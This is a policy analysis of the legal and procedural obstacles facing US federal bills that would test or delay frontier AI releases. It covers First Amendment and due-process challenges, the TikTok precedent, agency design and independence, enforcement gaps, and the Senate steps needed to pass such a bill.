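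The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nearly produced a more direct ruling. Legion, a legal-software company that used Fable 5, sued on June 23 and said the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. One of its arguments was that the models were "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from government control, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. More suits are likely. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

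### The TikTok case

The Supreme Court's decision on TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance, is the best guide to how the Court might treat a law slowing AI releases. President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024, as part of a foreign aid package. The law gave ByteDance 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies could not distribute or support the app unless ByteDance had sold. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he first certified to Congress that a sale was well under way, with binding agreements in place.

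The penalty was up to $5,000 for each American user who kept access through a company's violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the most an app store could theoretically owe was

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

TikTok and a group of its users sued. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law in December 2024 and said the law would survive even strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the law on January 17, two days before the deadline.

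The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found that the law did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok, and that Congress had acted because a foreign adversary controlled the app and could use it to collect data on 170 million people. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that keeping the data from China was an important interest and that the law was not much broader than necessary, since TikTok could stay open under a new owner. It deferred to Congress's judgment that milder measures, such as the security agreement ByteDance had proposed, would not work. The government had also said it feared that China would manipulate what Americans saw, which comes closer to regulating content, but the Court said Congress would have passed the law because of the data collection alone.

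A pace rule could follow the same reasoning. Congress would be responding to what a model can do, and the burden would be milder than a forced sale because a developer could release the model once it passed a test or the waiting period ended. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and much of it rested on China's control of TikTok. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the government would need strong evidence about their models to earn the same deference. The TikTok decision relied on evidence that Congress and the executive branch had gathered, so a sponsor should build a similar record in committee hearings before the bill passes.

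The courts upheld the law, but the government then did not enforce it for a year. TikTok shut down for American users on the night of January 18, 2025, and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, although he had not made the certification that the law required. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February 13, after they had received written assurances that the department would not sue them. Trump extended the delay four more times. ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new joint venture on January 22, 2026, 368 days after the deadline.

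Courts very rarely order a president to enforce a law, and a president who thinks release rules are a mistake could suspend them in the same way. The huge penalty still had some effect, since two of the world's richest companies obeyed the law for more than three weeks after Trump's order. They had reason to worry that a later administration could sue them for violations under this one. Sponsors of an AI law could increase that worry by stating in the law that a promise not to enforce it is no defense.

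### Orders issued before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government acts. Courts decide how much process a company is owed by weighing what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's need to move quickly.

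In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous coal mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed regulators to suspend a bank officer even though a decision could take up to 90 days. The FRONTIER Act requires a decision within 30 days of the company's request, so courts would probably uphold its provisional orders. *Mallen* is an imperfect precedent, though, because a grand jury had already indicted the officer, while the act lets the secretary stop a model based only on the secretary's own preliminary view.

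A challenge that combined due process with free speech would pose a greater risk. If judges treated a model's release as speech, they might reject the 45 days that the act allows to pass without court review of the evidence, and demand the quick ruling that *Freedman* required for films. Early confirmation by a judge would remove most of this risk.

A court has already ruled against the government for skipping these steps with an AI company. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and said so publicly. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. In August she ruled that the designation was retaliation and did not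 rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, and that the government had violated free speech and due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. Anthropic could still lose a related case in the appeals court in Washington, which earlier refused to suspend the designation, deferring to the military during the conflict with Iran. A commerce secretary who stopped a model because of a documented test result would be much safer in court than one who acted after a public quarrel.

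A company's claim to due process also depends on what it already has. A company selling a model has more to lose than one still waiting for permission, so its claim is stronger. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Due process also requires criminal laws to give fair warning of what they forbid. A court could find the Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence too vague and refuse to enforce the bill's prison terms. The recklessness requirement helps the government somewhat, but clear published tests would help more.

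### Does a delay take the company's property?

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a model it couldn't sell might claim that the government had taken the model.

A claim that slowing releases takes AI companies' property without compensation would probably lose. When a regulation limits the use of property without seizing it, courts look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government action. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that traders in eagle feathers were owed nothing when federal law banned the sale of feathers they already owned. It has since said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. AI companies have been publicly debating such rules for years. A rule that covered only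 deployment would also leave them free to use the model themselves.

It is less clear whether a pause on construction would be a taking. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking, but suggested that courts should be skeptical of any lasting more than a year. Sanders's proposed data center moratorium has no end date and would stop projects already under way. An owner with a half-built site would have one of the better takings claims against any of these bills. Exempting projects that had already broken ground would reduce the cost but also weaken the law.

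Trade secrets are property too, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court said that the government could owe compensation for disclosing secret data it had promised to keep confidential. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary demand a model's weights and training data without promising confidentiality. Companies would fight those demands, so the sponsors should add strict secrecy rules. The companies would also need to identify their trade secrets precisely. xAI argued that California's training data law took its trade secrets, but failed at the first stage because it hadn't done this, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

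A takings claim usually can't stop a federal law. The owner sues for money in the Court of Federal Claims while the law stays in force, so the risk for Congress is mainly to the budget.

### Which designs are safest in court?

| Design, from least to most exposed | Most serious challenge | Best protection |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | An open-ended license is a prior restraint | A fixed deadline and published standards |
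| Emergency order | The official acted without fair process, or to punish a critic | A written finding and quick review by a judge |
| Ban on training | The ban stops harmless models too, and its terms are vague | A compute threshold and an end date |
| Ban on publishing weights | The ban stops publication itself | A finding that the particular model is dangerous |

A testing rule ranks first because it treats every developer alike, delays releases without forbidding them, and closely resembles what Congress already does with drugs and aircraft. An emergency order restricts less overall, since it affects one model for a limited time. But it gives officials far more opportunity to abuse their power, and courts look closely at government actions that single out one company.

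The order of the last two is debatable. A ban on training is much broader and would cost companies more. But training is a private industrial process, and a company training a model has not yet communicated anything to the public. Publishing weights gives information to anyone who wants it, including researchers who study how models work, and the First Amendment protects publication most strongly. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both began with someone who wanted to post code online for free. Current export rules also generally exempt published software, which a company could cite as evidence that Congress and the agencies have long seen a speech problem here.

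A ban on publishing weights could still survive a constitutional challenge if the government had found in testing that the model could, for example, carry out a major cyberattack. Nobody can recall published weights, so the government could credibly argue that no milder measure would work. A ban on publishing the weights of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, dangerous or not, would be much harder to defend. The Sanders-Casar bill might be just as hard to defend until its sponsors tighten that definition of superintelligence.

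## Who would enforce the rules, and could courts strike them down?

Courts could strike down a release rule because of how Congress delegated authority to an agency, even if the rule satisfies the First Amendment. A rule that survives legal challenges could still have no effect if the official in charge doesn't want to enforce it. Sponsors can reduce both risks in how they draft the bill, starting with their choice of regulator.

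### Which agency should do it?

| Regulator | Who proposed it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Hawley and Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Secure laboratories and weapons scientists | Works with AI companies on its own research |
| Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Obernolte and Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | Same department as the government's AI testers | The bill provides almost no money or staff |
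| AI safety board inside Commerce | Warner, Schatz and Kim | No single official decides | The president could probably fire the members |
| New independent agency | The White House has considered a version | Has only one job | Takes time to build, and may not stay independent |

The Energy Department would be among the best at testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. But it also has a stake in AI's success. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the department is building AI tools for science with some of the companies it would regulate. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a new commission.

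S. 2938 says that a violator "shall be fined", but not who brings the case or whether the fine is civil. The Justice Department would presumably have to sue, and a company could argue that the fine is a criminal penalty, which would require the government to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. The sponsors could fix this by calling the fine a "civil penalty" and naming the attorney general as the enforcer.

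The Commerce Department already has an office that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the FRONTIER Act never mentions it. Instead, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the act creates the new under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. The under secretary would start without an office and have 180 days to write most of the rules. An earlier draft gave most of the job to CAISI, authorized $100 million a year for three years, and let the center pay technical staff above the normal government scale. Restoring those provisions would help, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

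Democratic Senators Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey have backed a permanent AI safety board within Commerce, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

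Warner's July bill, S. 5061, has a different body, an AI Risk Board inside NIST. The bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency is one of the best organizations at judging whether a model can hack, but it works largely in secret, so outsiders would have trouble checking its conclusions.

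A new agency could avoid these conflicts. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices stockbrokers (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The more traditional model is a commission of about five members from both parties who serve fixed terms. The president can fire them only for a good reason, a protection that the Supreme Court has now made very hard to keep.

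### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect commissioners by limiting the reasons for firing them. For example, the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Trump fired a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway, and on June 29, 2026, the Court sided with him 6 to 3 and overruled the 1935 case.

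The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to fire them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding regulations, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court. An AI commission that set release standards or took companies to court would do at least one of these. Congress can still create such a commission, but it may not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to the opinion as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

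The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. It ruled against Trump's firing of a Fed governor because the administration had not let her argue her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Sponsors probably could not win the same exception for an AI board by describing it as a Federal Reserve for computing, because the exception rests on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new board would lack.

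Congress can still control how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. How well this works depends on whether companies can release models when the board cannot act. Suppose a board has five members, three from the president's party, and four must agree before a company can release a model. The three members from the president's party cannot clear a dangerous model alone. If the president fires the other two, the board cannot clear any model until the Senate confirms replacements. But if the law allowed every release unless four members objected, firing those two would let companies release any model immediately.

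The drawback is delay, because two members could also hold up a harmless model. A less ambitious option is a board that only tests models and publishes the results, while the commerce secretary makes the binding decisions. Its members would have a stronger claim to protection from firing, because the board would not enforce anything against a company, but the Court has not said whether that is enough.

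### How much must Congress decide itself?

Three lines of Supreme Court cases limit what Congress can leave to a regulator. Each can turn on a single sentence, so the examples below compare a risky sentence with a safer one. (The sentences are invented.)

The **nondelegation doctrine** bars Congress from handing its power to legislate to an agency. In practice, an agency can fill in a great deal as long as the law gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for giving a federal agency or the president too little guidance in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6 to 3 to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collect money from phone companies, with no dollar limit, to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The Court reasoned that Congress had said what the money was for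 and had limited the total to what was "sufficient" for that purpose.

It would be risky for the statute to say "The Under Secretary shall prevent the release of unsafe models." A safer version would say "The Under Secretary shall prohibit the deployment of a frontier model if testing shows that it would materially help a person without specialist training make a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people."

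The first sentence might survive under current law, but the three dissenters wanted a stricter standard and need only two more votes for a majority. The second specifies the harm and the evidence, and leaves the design of the tests to experts in model testing. Sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill should be especially careful if its prison terms would apply to breaches of the new department's rules, because the Court has left open whether Congress must give an agency more guidance when breaking its rules is a crime.

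When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, some justices require clear authorization from Congress, not vague or old language. The Supreme Court applied this rule, called the major questions doctrine, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the EPA from using a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal.

The tariff case of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, is a closer warning. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that "regulate" did not cover tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. An AI law that grants vague powers could therefore lose the votes even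 of justices who don't accept the doctrine.

In court, a statute that says "The Secretary may prohibit the training, internal use or deployment of a frontier model for up to 90 days" would be safer than one that says "The Secretary may regulate frontier models to protect the public," which is risky wording.

If the secretary used the first sentence to stop all training for a year, the companies would argue that Congress never agreed to a pause, and they might well win. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by listing the activities that the secretary can stop. But the act lets the under secretary charge fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. A regulator would need explicit authority to make companies pay for testing, because after the tariff case a power to "regulate" probably doesn't include a power to charge.

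For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. But the Court said Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and judges then mainly check that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set.

S. 5061 would be exposed to this because it has no compute threshold (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers models that show, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. If a developer disputed the board's decision that its model was covered, a judge might have to decide what counts as a high level of performance.

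It would be risky in court for the bill to say only, "This Act applies to models that pose a serious risk." It would be safer to add, "as the Under Secretary defines that term by rule, based on tests of the abilities listed in section 2."

The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so courts should respect those criteria. But it doesn't assign anyone to define when a model "materially contributes" to a disaster, so judges would ultimately decide what that part of the definition of catastrophic risk means.

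A fourth problem, which affects fines, is that the Court has also limited agencies' power to decide cases before their own judges, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that a fund manager accused of fraud had a right to a jury before the government could fine him. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring the government to sue in federal court. A sponsor who wanted faster fines might let the commerce secretary impose them directly, but a company could use *Jarkesy* to challenge the first fine.

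### Can Congress keep a veto over the rules?

An AI law cannot let the Senate cancel an agency's rules on its own, though senators may want that power if they give the agency broad authority. Congress put this kind of veto into roughly 200 laws before the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The government had agreed not to deport Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. Immigration law let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House voted to deport him. The Court held that the House's vote was lawmaking, which requires both chambers to pass the same text and send it to the president.

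S. 2938 avoids the defect because the joint resolution it requires for any new definition goes through both chambers and to the president, like any other law. But the bill has no fast track for the resolution, so it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose that developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and that writing the rule and passing the resolution take two years:

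10^26 ÷ 2^2 = 2.5 × 10^25

By then, a model trained with a quarter of the threshold could do what a covered model does today, and nobody would have to test it.

Congress could instead set a range in the law: "The Secretary may by rule set the threshold at any level from 10^25 to 10^27 operations." The secretary could then adjust the threshold quickly within that range. If senators still wanted to approve each change, they could commit to voting on it within 30 days, with no filibuster, as they have done for some trade agreements.

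Congress can also cancel recent agency rules under the Congressional Review Act. A resolution to do so needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the president can veto it. Presidents rarely approve canceling their own agencies' rules, so Congress mostly uses the act just after a new president takes office, to cancel rules issued under the previous president.

### The FRONTIER Act's private auditors

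The FRONTIER Act's IVOs are private, and the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies, because nobody elected them and no official controls them. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private nonprofit company to calculate how much the FCC's subsidy program needs, because the FCC makes the final decision.

In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. An AI watchdog modeled on FINRA would need the same kind of government review before it could shut a company out of the market.

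Most of what IVOs do should be safe from this challenge, since only the commerce secretary can stop a model. The exception is corrective action. The House text requires the under secretary to write rules on when it is mandatory, and if those rules required companies to do whatever an IVO recommended, the IVO would be making binding decisions. Adding one sentence would solve this: "No corrective action is binding until the Under Secretary approves it."

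Cantwell's plan is more vulnerable to a court challenge, because a private auditor could block a release by refusing to clear the model. A developer should be able to appeal that refusal to a government official, who would have to decide within, say, 30 days.

The act also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If an IVO approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, not just carelessness. Few companies would take the job without this protection, because one mistake might cost them billions of dollars. But the protection leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for a careless IVO, and the under secretary would decide whether to impose it.

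### Who appoints the under secretary?

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. For "inferior officers", Congress can let the head of a department make the appointment alone. The FRONTIER Act lets a department head appoint the under secretary this way, so a company could challenge every rule the under secretary wrote by arguing that the job is too powerful for an inferior officer.

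The company would probably lose. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a panel that decides which preventive treatments insurers must cover for free. It held that the members were inferior officers because the health secretary could fire them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The commerce secretary could also fire the under secretary, because the power to appoint someone normally includes the power to remove them.

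The act is less clear about whether the secretary could overturn the under secretary's rules. This matters because in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Court found that patent judges had too much power for inferior officers, since nobody above them could review their decisions. The sponsors could add: "The Secretary may review and reverse any decision of the Under Secretary." That would make the act safer in court but give the secretary even more control over a job that calls for technical judgment.

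Senate confirmation would solve the legal problem without that sentence. The president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office would also have had the White House nominate its head. Confirmation would give a Democratic Senate some influence in 2027, because senators could refuse to confirm anyone who would not promise to enforce the law. That might leave the job vacant for a long time, but the law could have the director of CAISI do it until the Senate confirmed someone.

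### What if the administration will not enforce the law?

A company that breaks a release rule has little to fear if the attorney general won't sue it, and courts rarely order the government to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the FDA had refused death-row prisoners' request to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. These rulings made the president's refusal to enforce the TikTok law nearly impossible to challenge in court.

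**Duties and deadlines.** Congress can make an agency do specific tasks. Federal law lets people sue over action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that they can do so only when the law requires the agency to take a discrete step. A court could therefore enforce "The Under Secretary shall issue licensing rules within 180 days" but not "The Under Secretary shall protect the public from dangerous models", because a judge would have to run the program to enforce the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so no court could require one, however dangerous the model.

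Even a firm deadline has limited force. If the under secretary missed the 180-day deadline, a judge would usually set a new date, perhaps a year away. The judge could not dictate what the rules say, so an unwilling official could still issue weak rules.

The person suing also needs legal standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Fear of a future AI disaster usually isn't enough. But under S. 2938, a company that could not release its model because the energy secretary had failed to set up the testing program would have a very strong case. Congress can use this by writing laws under which an agency's delay hurts companies, so that they push the agency to act. In 1984 it gave the EPA a series of deadlines for setting standards on burying hazardous waste, and banned burial of any waste for which the EPA missed the last deadline. The EPA was often late, but it finished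 the final set of standards on time, in May 1990. An AI law could likewise forbid the release of new frontier models if the testing rules were not ready on time. An agency might meet the deadline with rules that required almost nothing, so the law should also set minimum standards.

**State attorneys general.** The FRONTIER Act lets a state's attorney general sign up to receive companies' incident reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. One willing state would be enough to enforce the Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so several states would probably be willing.

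But state suits have two serious limits. States can enforce the reporting and auditing rules but not emergency orders, which only the US attorney general can take to court. If the attorney general sues a company over the same violation, the state's case also stops until the federal case ends. An administration that wanted to protect a company could sue it, move slowly and settle for a small amount. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution on the merits, the state's case could not resume. Congress could let the state's case resume after a year if the federal case had not gone to trial, and require a judge to approve any settlement.

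The act also bars states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the same areas, so a state might have no other law to use. Sponsors could delay that bar until the under secretary had issued all the required rules. Companies that prefer one national standard would then have a reason to want the federal system to work.

**Private suits.** The FRONTIER Act doesn't let private people or companies sue developers that break the rules, but Congress could. These plaintiffs would need standing too. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to businesses seek damages over those reports. If a law let "any person" sue over an untested model, courts would dismiss most of the cases. A company that a model had hacked could sue, but only after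 the damage. The most useful plaintiff might be a rival that waited for its own tests and lost customers to a developer that didn't wait, because it could sue before anyone got hurt and could afford good lawyers.

Companies might also argue, citing *Slaughter*, that only officials who answer to the president may enforce federal law. States and private plaintiffs have long enforced consumer and environmental laws, so courts would have to upend a long-established practice to accept this argument.

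**The next administration.** The government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. If S. 2938 took effect on March 1, 2027, and a company ignored it until a new president took office on January 20, 2029, the company would have been in violation for 691 days:

691 × $1,000,000 = $691 million

That is the minimum, and the new attorney general would have until early 2032 to sue for all of it. The largest developers could afford to pay, but a publicly traded one might have to warn investors about the risk. The threat would be weaker for a company that expected the same party to win in 2028. Sponsors could extend the deadline to ten years, so that a company would have to bet on the same party winning more than one election.

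## How does an AI bill pass the Senate and survive a veto?

If Maria Cantwell turned her October principles, including the audit before release, into a bill and introduced it in January 2027, she would need at least four Republican senators to help end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, she would need many more Republicans in both chambers to override him.

### Which committee gets the bill

The Senate's presiding officer sends each new bill to a committee on the advice of the parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan expert on procedure. The whole bill normally goes to the committee that handles its main subject. Other committees can share it only if every senator agrees or both party leaders propose it, so sponsors draft their bills with the referral in mind.

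| If the bill is mainly about | Committee with the best claim |
|---|---|
| Technical standards from NIST | Commerce |
| Crimes, or a right to sue developers | Judiciary |
| A new department, or shutdown orders from Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Testing in the Energy Department's laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Export controls on chips or models | Banking |
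| Access to models for the National Security Agency | Intelligence |

This system has favored the Commerce Committee. The committee received S. 2938, although Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run the testing. It also received the Sanders superintelligence bill, which would create a new department. Hawley and Blumenthal sit on Judiciary and Homeland Security but not on Commerce, so they had no committee vote on their own bill.

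Cantwell's bill would be easy to get through the Commerce Committee, because it relies on NIST, which the committee oversees. As the committee's likely chair, she could schedule hearings and a vote within weeks, and Democrats could approve the bill without any Republican votes. But if every Republican on the committee voted no, she would have little reason to expect four Republicans to support it on the floor.

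Some Democrats think AI needs a separate committee. In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee on AI in letters to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House, which he said would complement existing committees and leave them their power to write laws, according to IBTimes UK. Cruz said that taking the issue away from Commerce and other committees "makes no sense", WFTV reported. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics first, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea.

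Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer, who beat Van Hollen on December 1, has not said where he stands. But his spokeswoman said he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming chairs, so he will probably leave the bills with them.

A new committee could end disputes over which committee handles AI bills, but only if the Senate let it send bills to the floor. Without that power, it would be another forum for questioning executives. Senators could also filibuster the resolution creating it, and a joint committee would need the House's agreement. A sponsor who wants a vote in 2027 would probably move faster through an existing committee.

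### Going around the committee

The majority leader can use Senate Rule XIV to skip the committee stage. The clerk must read a bill's title twice before the bill goes to committee. If a senator objects to any further step after the second reading, the bill goes onto the calendar, the list of measures ready for the Senate floor.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rule XIV Procedure for Placing Measures Directly on the Senate Calendar* (2025) gives an example from the 2025 government shutdown. On November 9, Thune asked for the first reading of S. 3168, a bill to pay federal employees during a shutdown. He then asked for the second reading and objected to his own request, which pushed that reading to the next day. On November 10, the clerk read the title again, Thune objected to sending the bill to committee, and the presiding officer put the bill on the calendar.

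Schumer could use this procedure if a chair refused to act on an AI bill, or if a serious incident made weeks of hearings seem too slow. But a pace rule passed this way would reach court without the kind of hearing record that helped Congress in the TikTok case. Senators who had no chance to amend the bill in committee would also have an easy reason to oppose it.

Shortly before the election, Senate Republicans brought up the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make states consider charging data center owners for the new power infrastructure their facilities need. The House had passed it 417 to 3, but no Senate committee had held a hearing on it, and Democrats stopped it in a procedural vote. Schumer called the bill "optional" on the floor, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

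### Holds, motions and cloture

Most bills that reach the Senate floor get there by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, as Cruz did with Warner's AI bill. In the week the data center bill failed, one objection stopped quick passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, while a bill about a Colorado reservoir passed because no senator objected.

A senator who plans to object usually tells their party's leader in advance. This notice is called a hold. Senators are supposed to disclose most holds in the *Congressional Record* within two days of session, though the Senate does little to enforce this. The majority leader can ignore a hold and bring up the bill by a motion to proceed, but that can take days of floor time.

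Any senator can make a motion to proceed, but in practice the majority leader controls its use. Senators offered 866 of these motions on legislation between 1979 and October 2024, and all but 52 came from the majority leader or apparently had the leader's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2024). Schumer will be majority leader from January, so a Republican who wanted a weaker AI bill could rarely force a vote on it.

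Senators can usually debate both the motion to proceed and the bill itself without limit, so opponents can filibuster twice. Opponents no longer have to keep talking to sustain a filibuster. To end debate, 16 senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. Cloture needs three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. After cloture, the Senate can still spend up to 30 more hours on the question, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. Senators can then offer only amendments that are relevant to the bill and were submitted before the cloture vote. This would stop an opponent from attaching, for example, a voter ID rule to Cantwell's bill at the last moment.

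### Nine days or one

The timetable below assumes that the Commerce Committee has approved Cantwell's bill, that the Senate meets every weekday at 10 a.m., and that opponents use all the time they can.

| Day | What happens | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Schumer moves to proceed, files for cloture, and withdraws the motion so that the Senate can do other work | None |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | Cloture vote on the motion to proceed | 60 |
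| Thursday, 5 p.m. | The 30 hours end and the Senate agrees to take up the bill. Schumer files for cloture on the bill | Simple majority |
| Friday | Debate and amendments | Simple majority for most amendments |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Cloture vote on the bill | 60 |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The 30 hours end and the Senate passes the bill | Simple majority |

The 30 hours run overnight only if every senator agrees or the Senate stays in session. If Cantwell negotiated a new version with Republicans and offered it as an amendment replacing the whole text, opponents could force a cloture vote on the amendment too. That would delay the final vote until about 11 p.m. on Wednesday.

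Nine days is a lot of time for a leader who also has to pass budgets and confirm nominees, so even a bill with 60 supporters may never get a vote. Van Hollen cited a bipartisan bill on antitrust rules for large technology companies, which never reached the floor in 2022, when Schumer was majority leader.

The Senate can spend days even on a measure that nobody votes against. On Monday, May 11, 2026, Thune filed for cloture on the motion to proceed to S. Res. 526, a resolution to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows. On Wednesday the Senate voted 99 to 0 to end debate on whether to take up the resolution, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *On the Floor*. It adopted the resolution by voice vote on Thursday, as LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SR526* (2026) records.

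The Senate can take up a bill sooner if both party leaders and at least seven senators from each party sign the cloture motion on the motion to proceed. The cloture vote then comes after one day of session, and the Senate skips the 30 hours of debate that would normally follow, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the timetable above, the Senate could take up the bill on Tuesday instead of Thursday. Thune helped negotiate an AI bill in September, so Schumer might get him to sign for a narrow one.

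If no senator objects, the Senate can introduce and pass a bill on the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* notes that the Senate can skip the committee stage by unanimous consent, even for a major bill.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | The sponsor introduces the bill |
| 11 a.m. | Both parties' leaders send it to every Senate office and ask for objections by 4 p.m. |
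| 4 p.m. | Nobody has objected |
| 6 p.m. | A senator asks for unanimous consent to take up the bill and pass it |
| 6:02 p.m. | The presiding officer hears no objection, and the bill passes without a roll call |

A pace rule will probably never pass this way, but a bill that only gave CAISI more staff for testing might have a chance.

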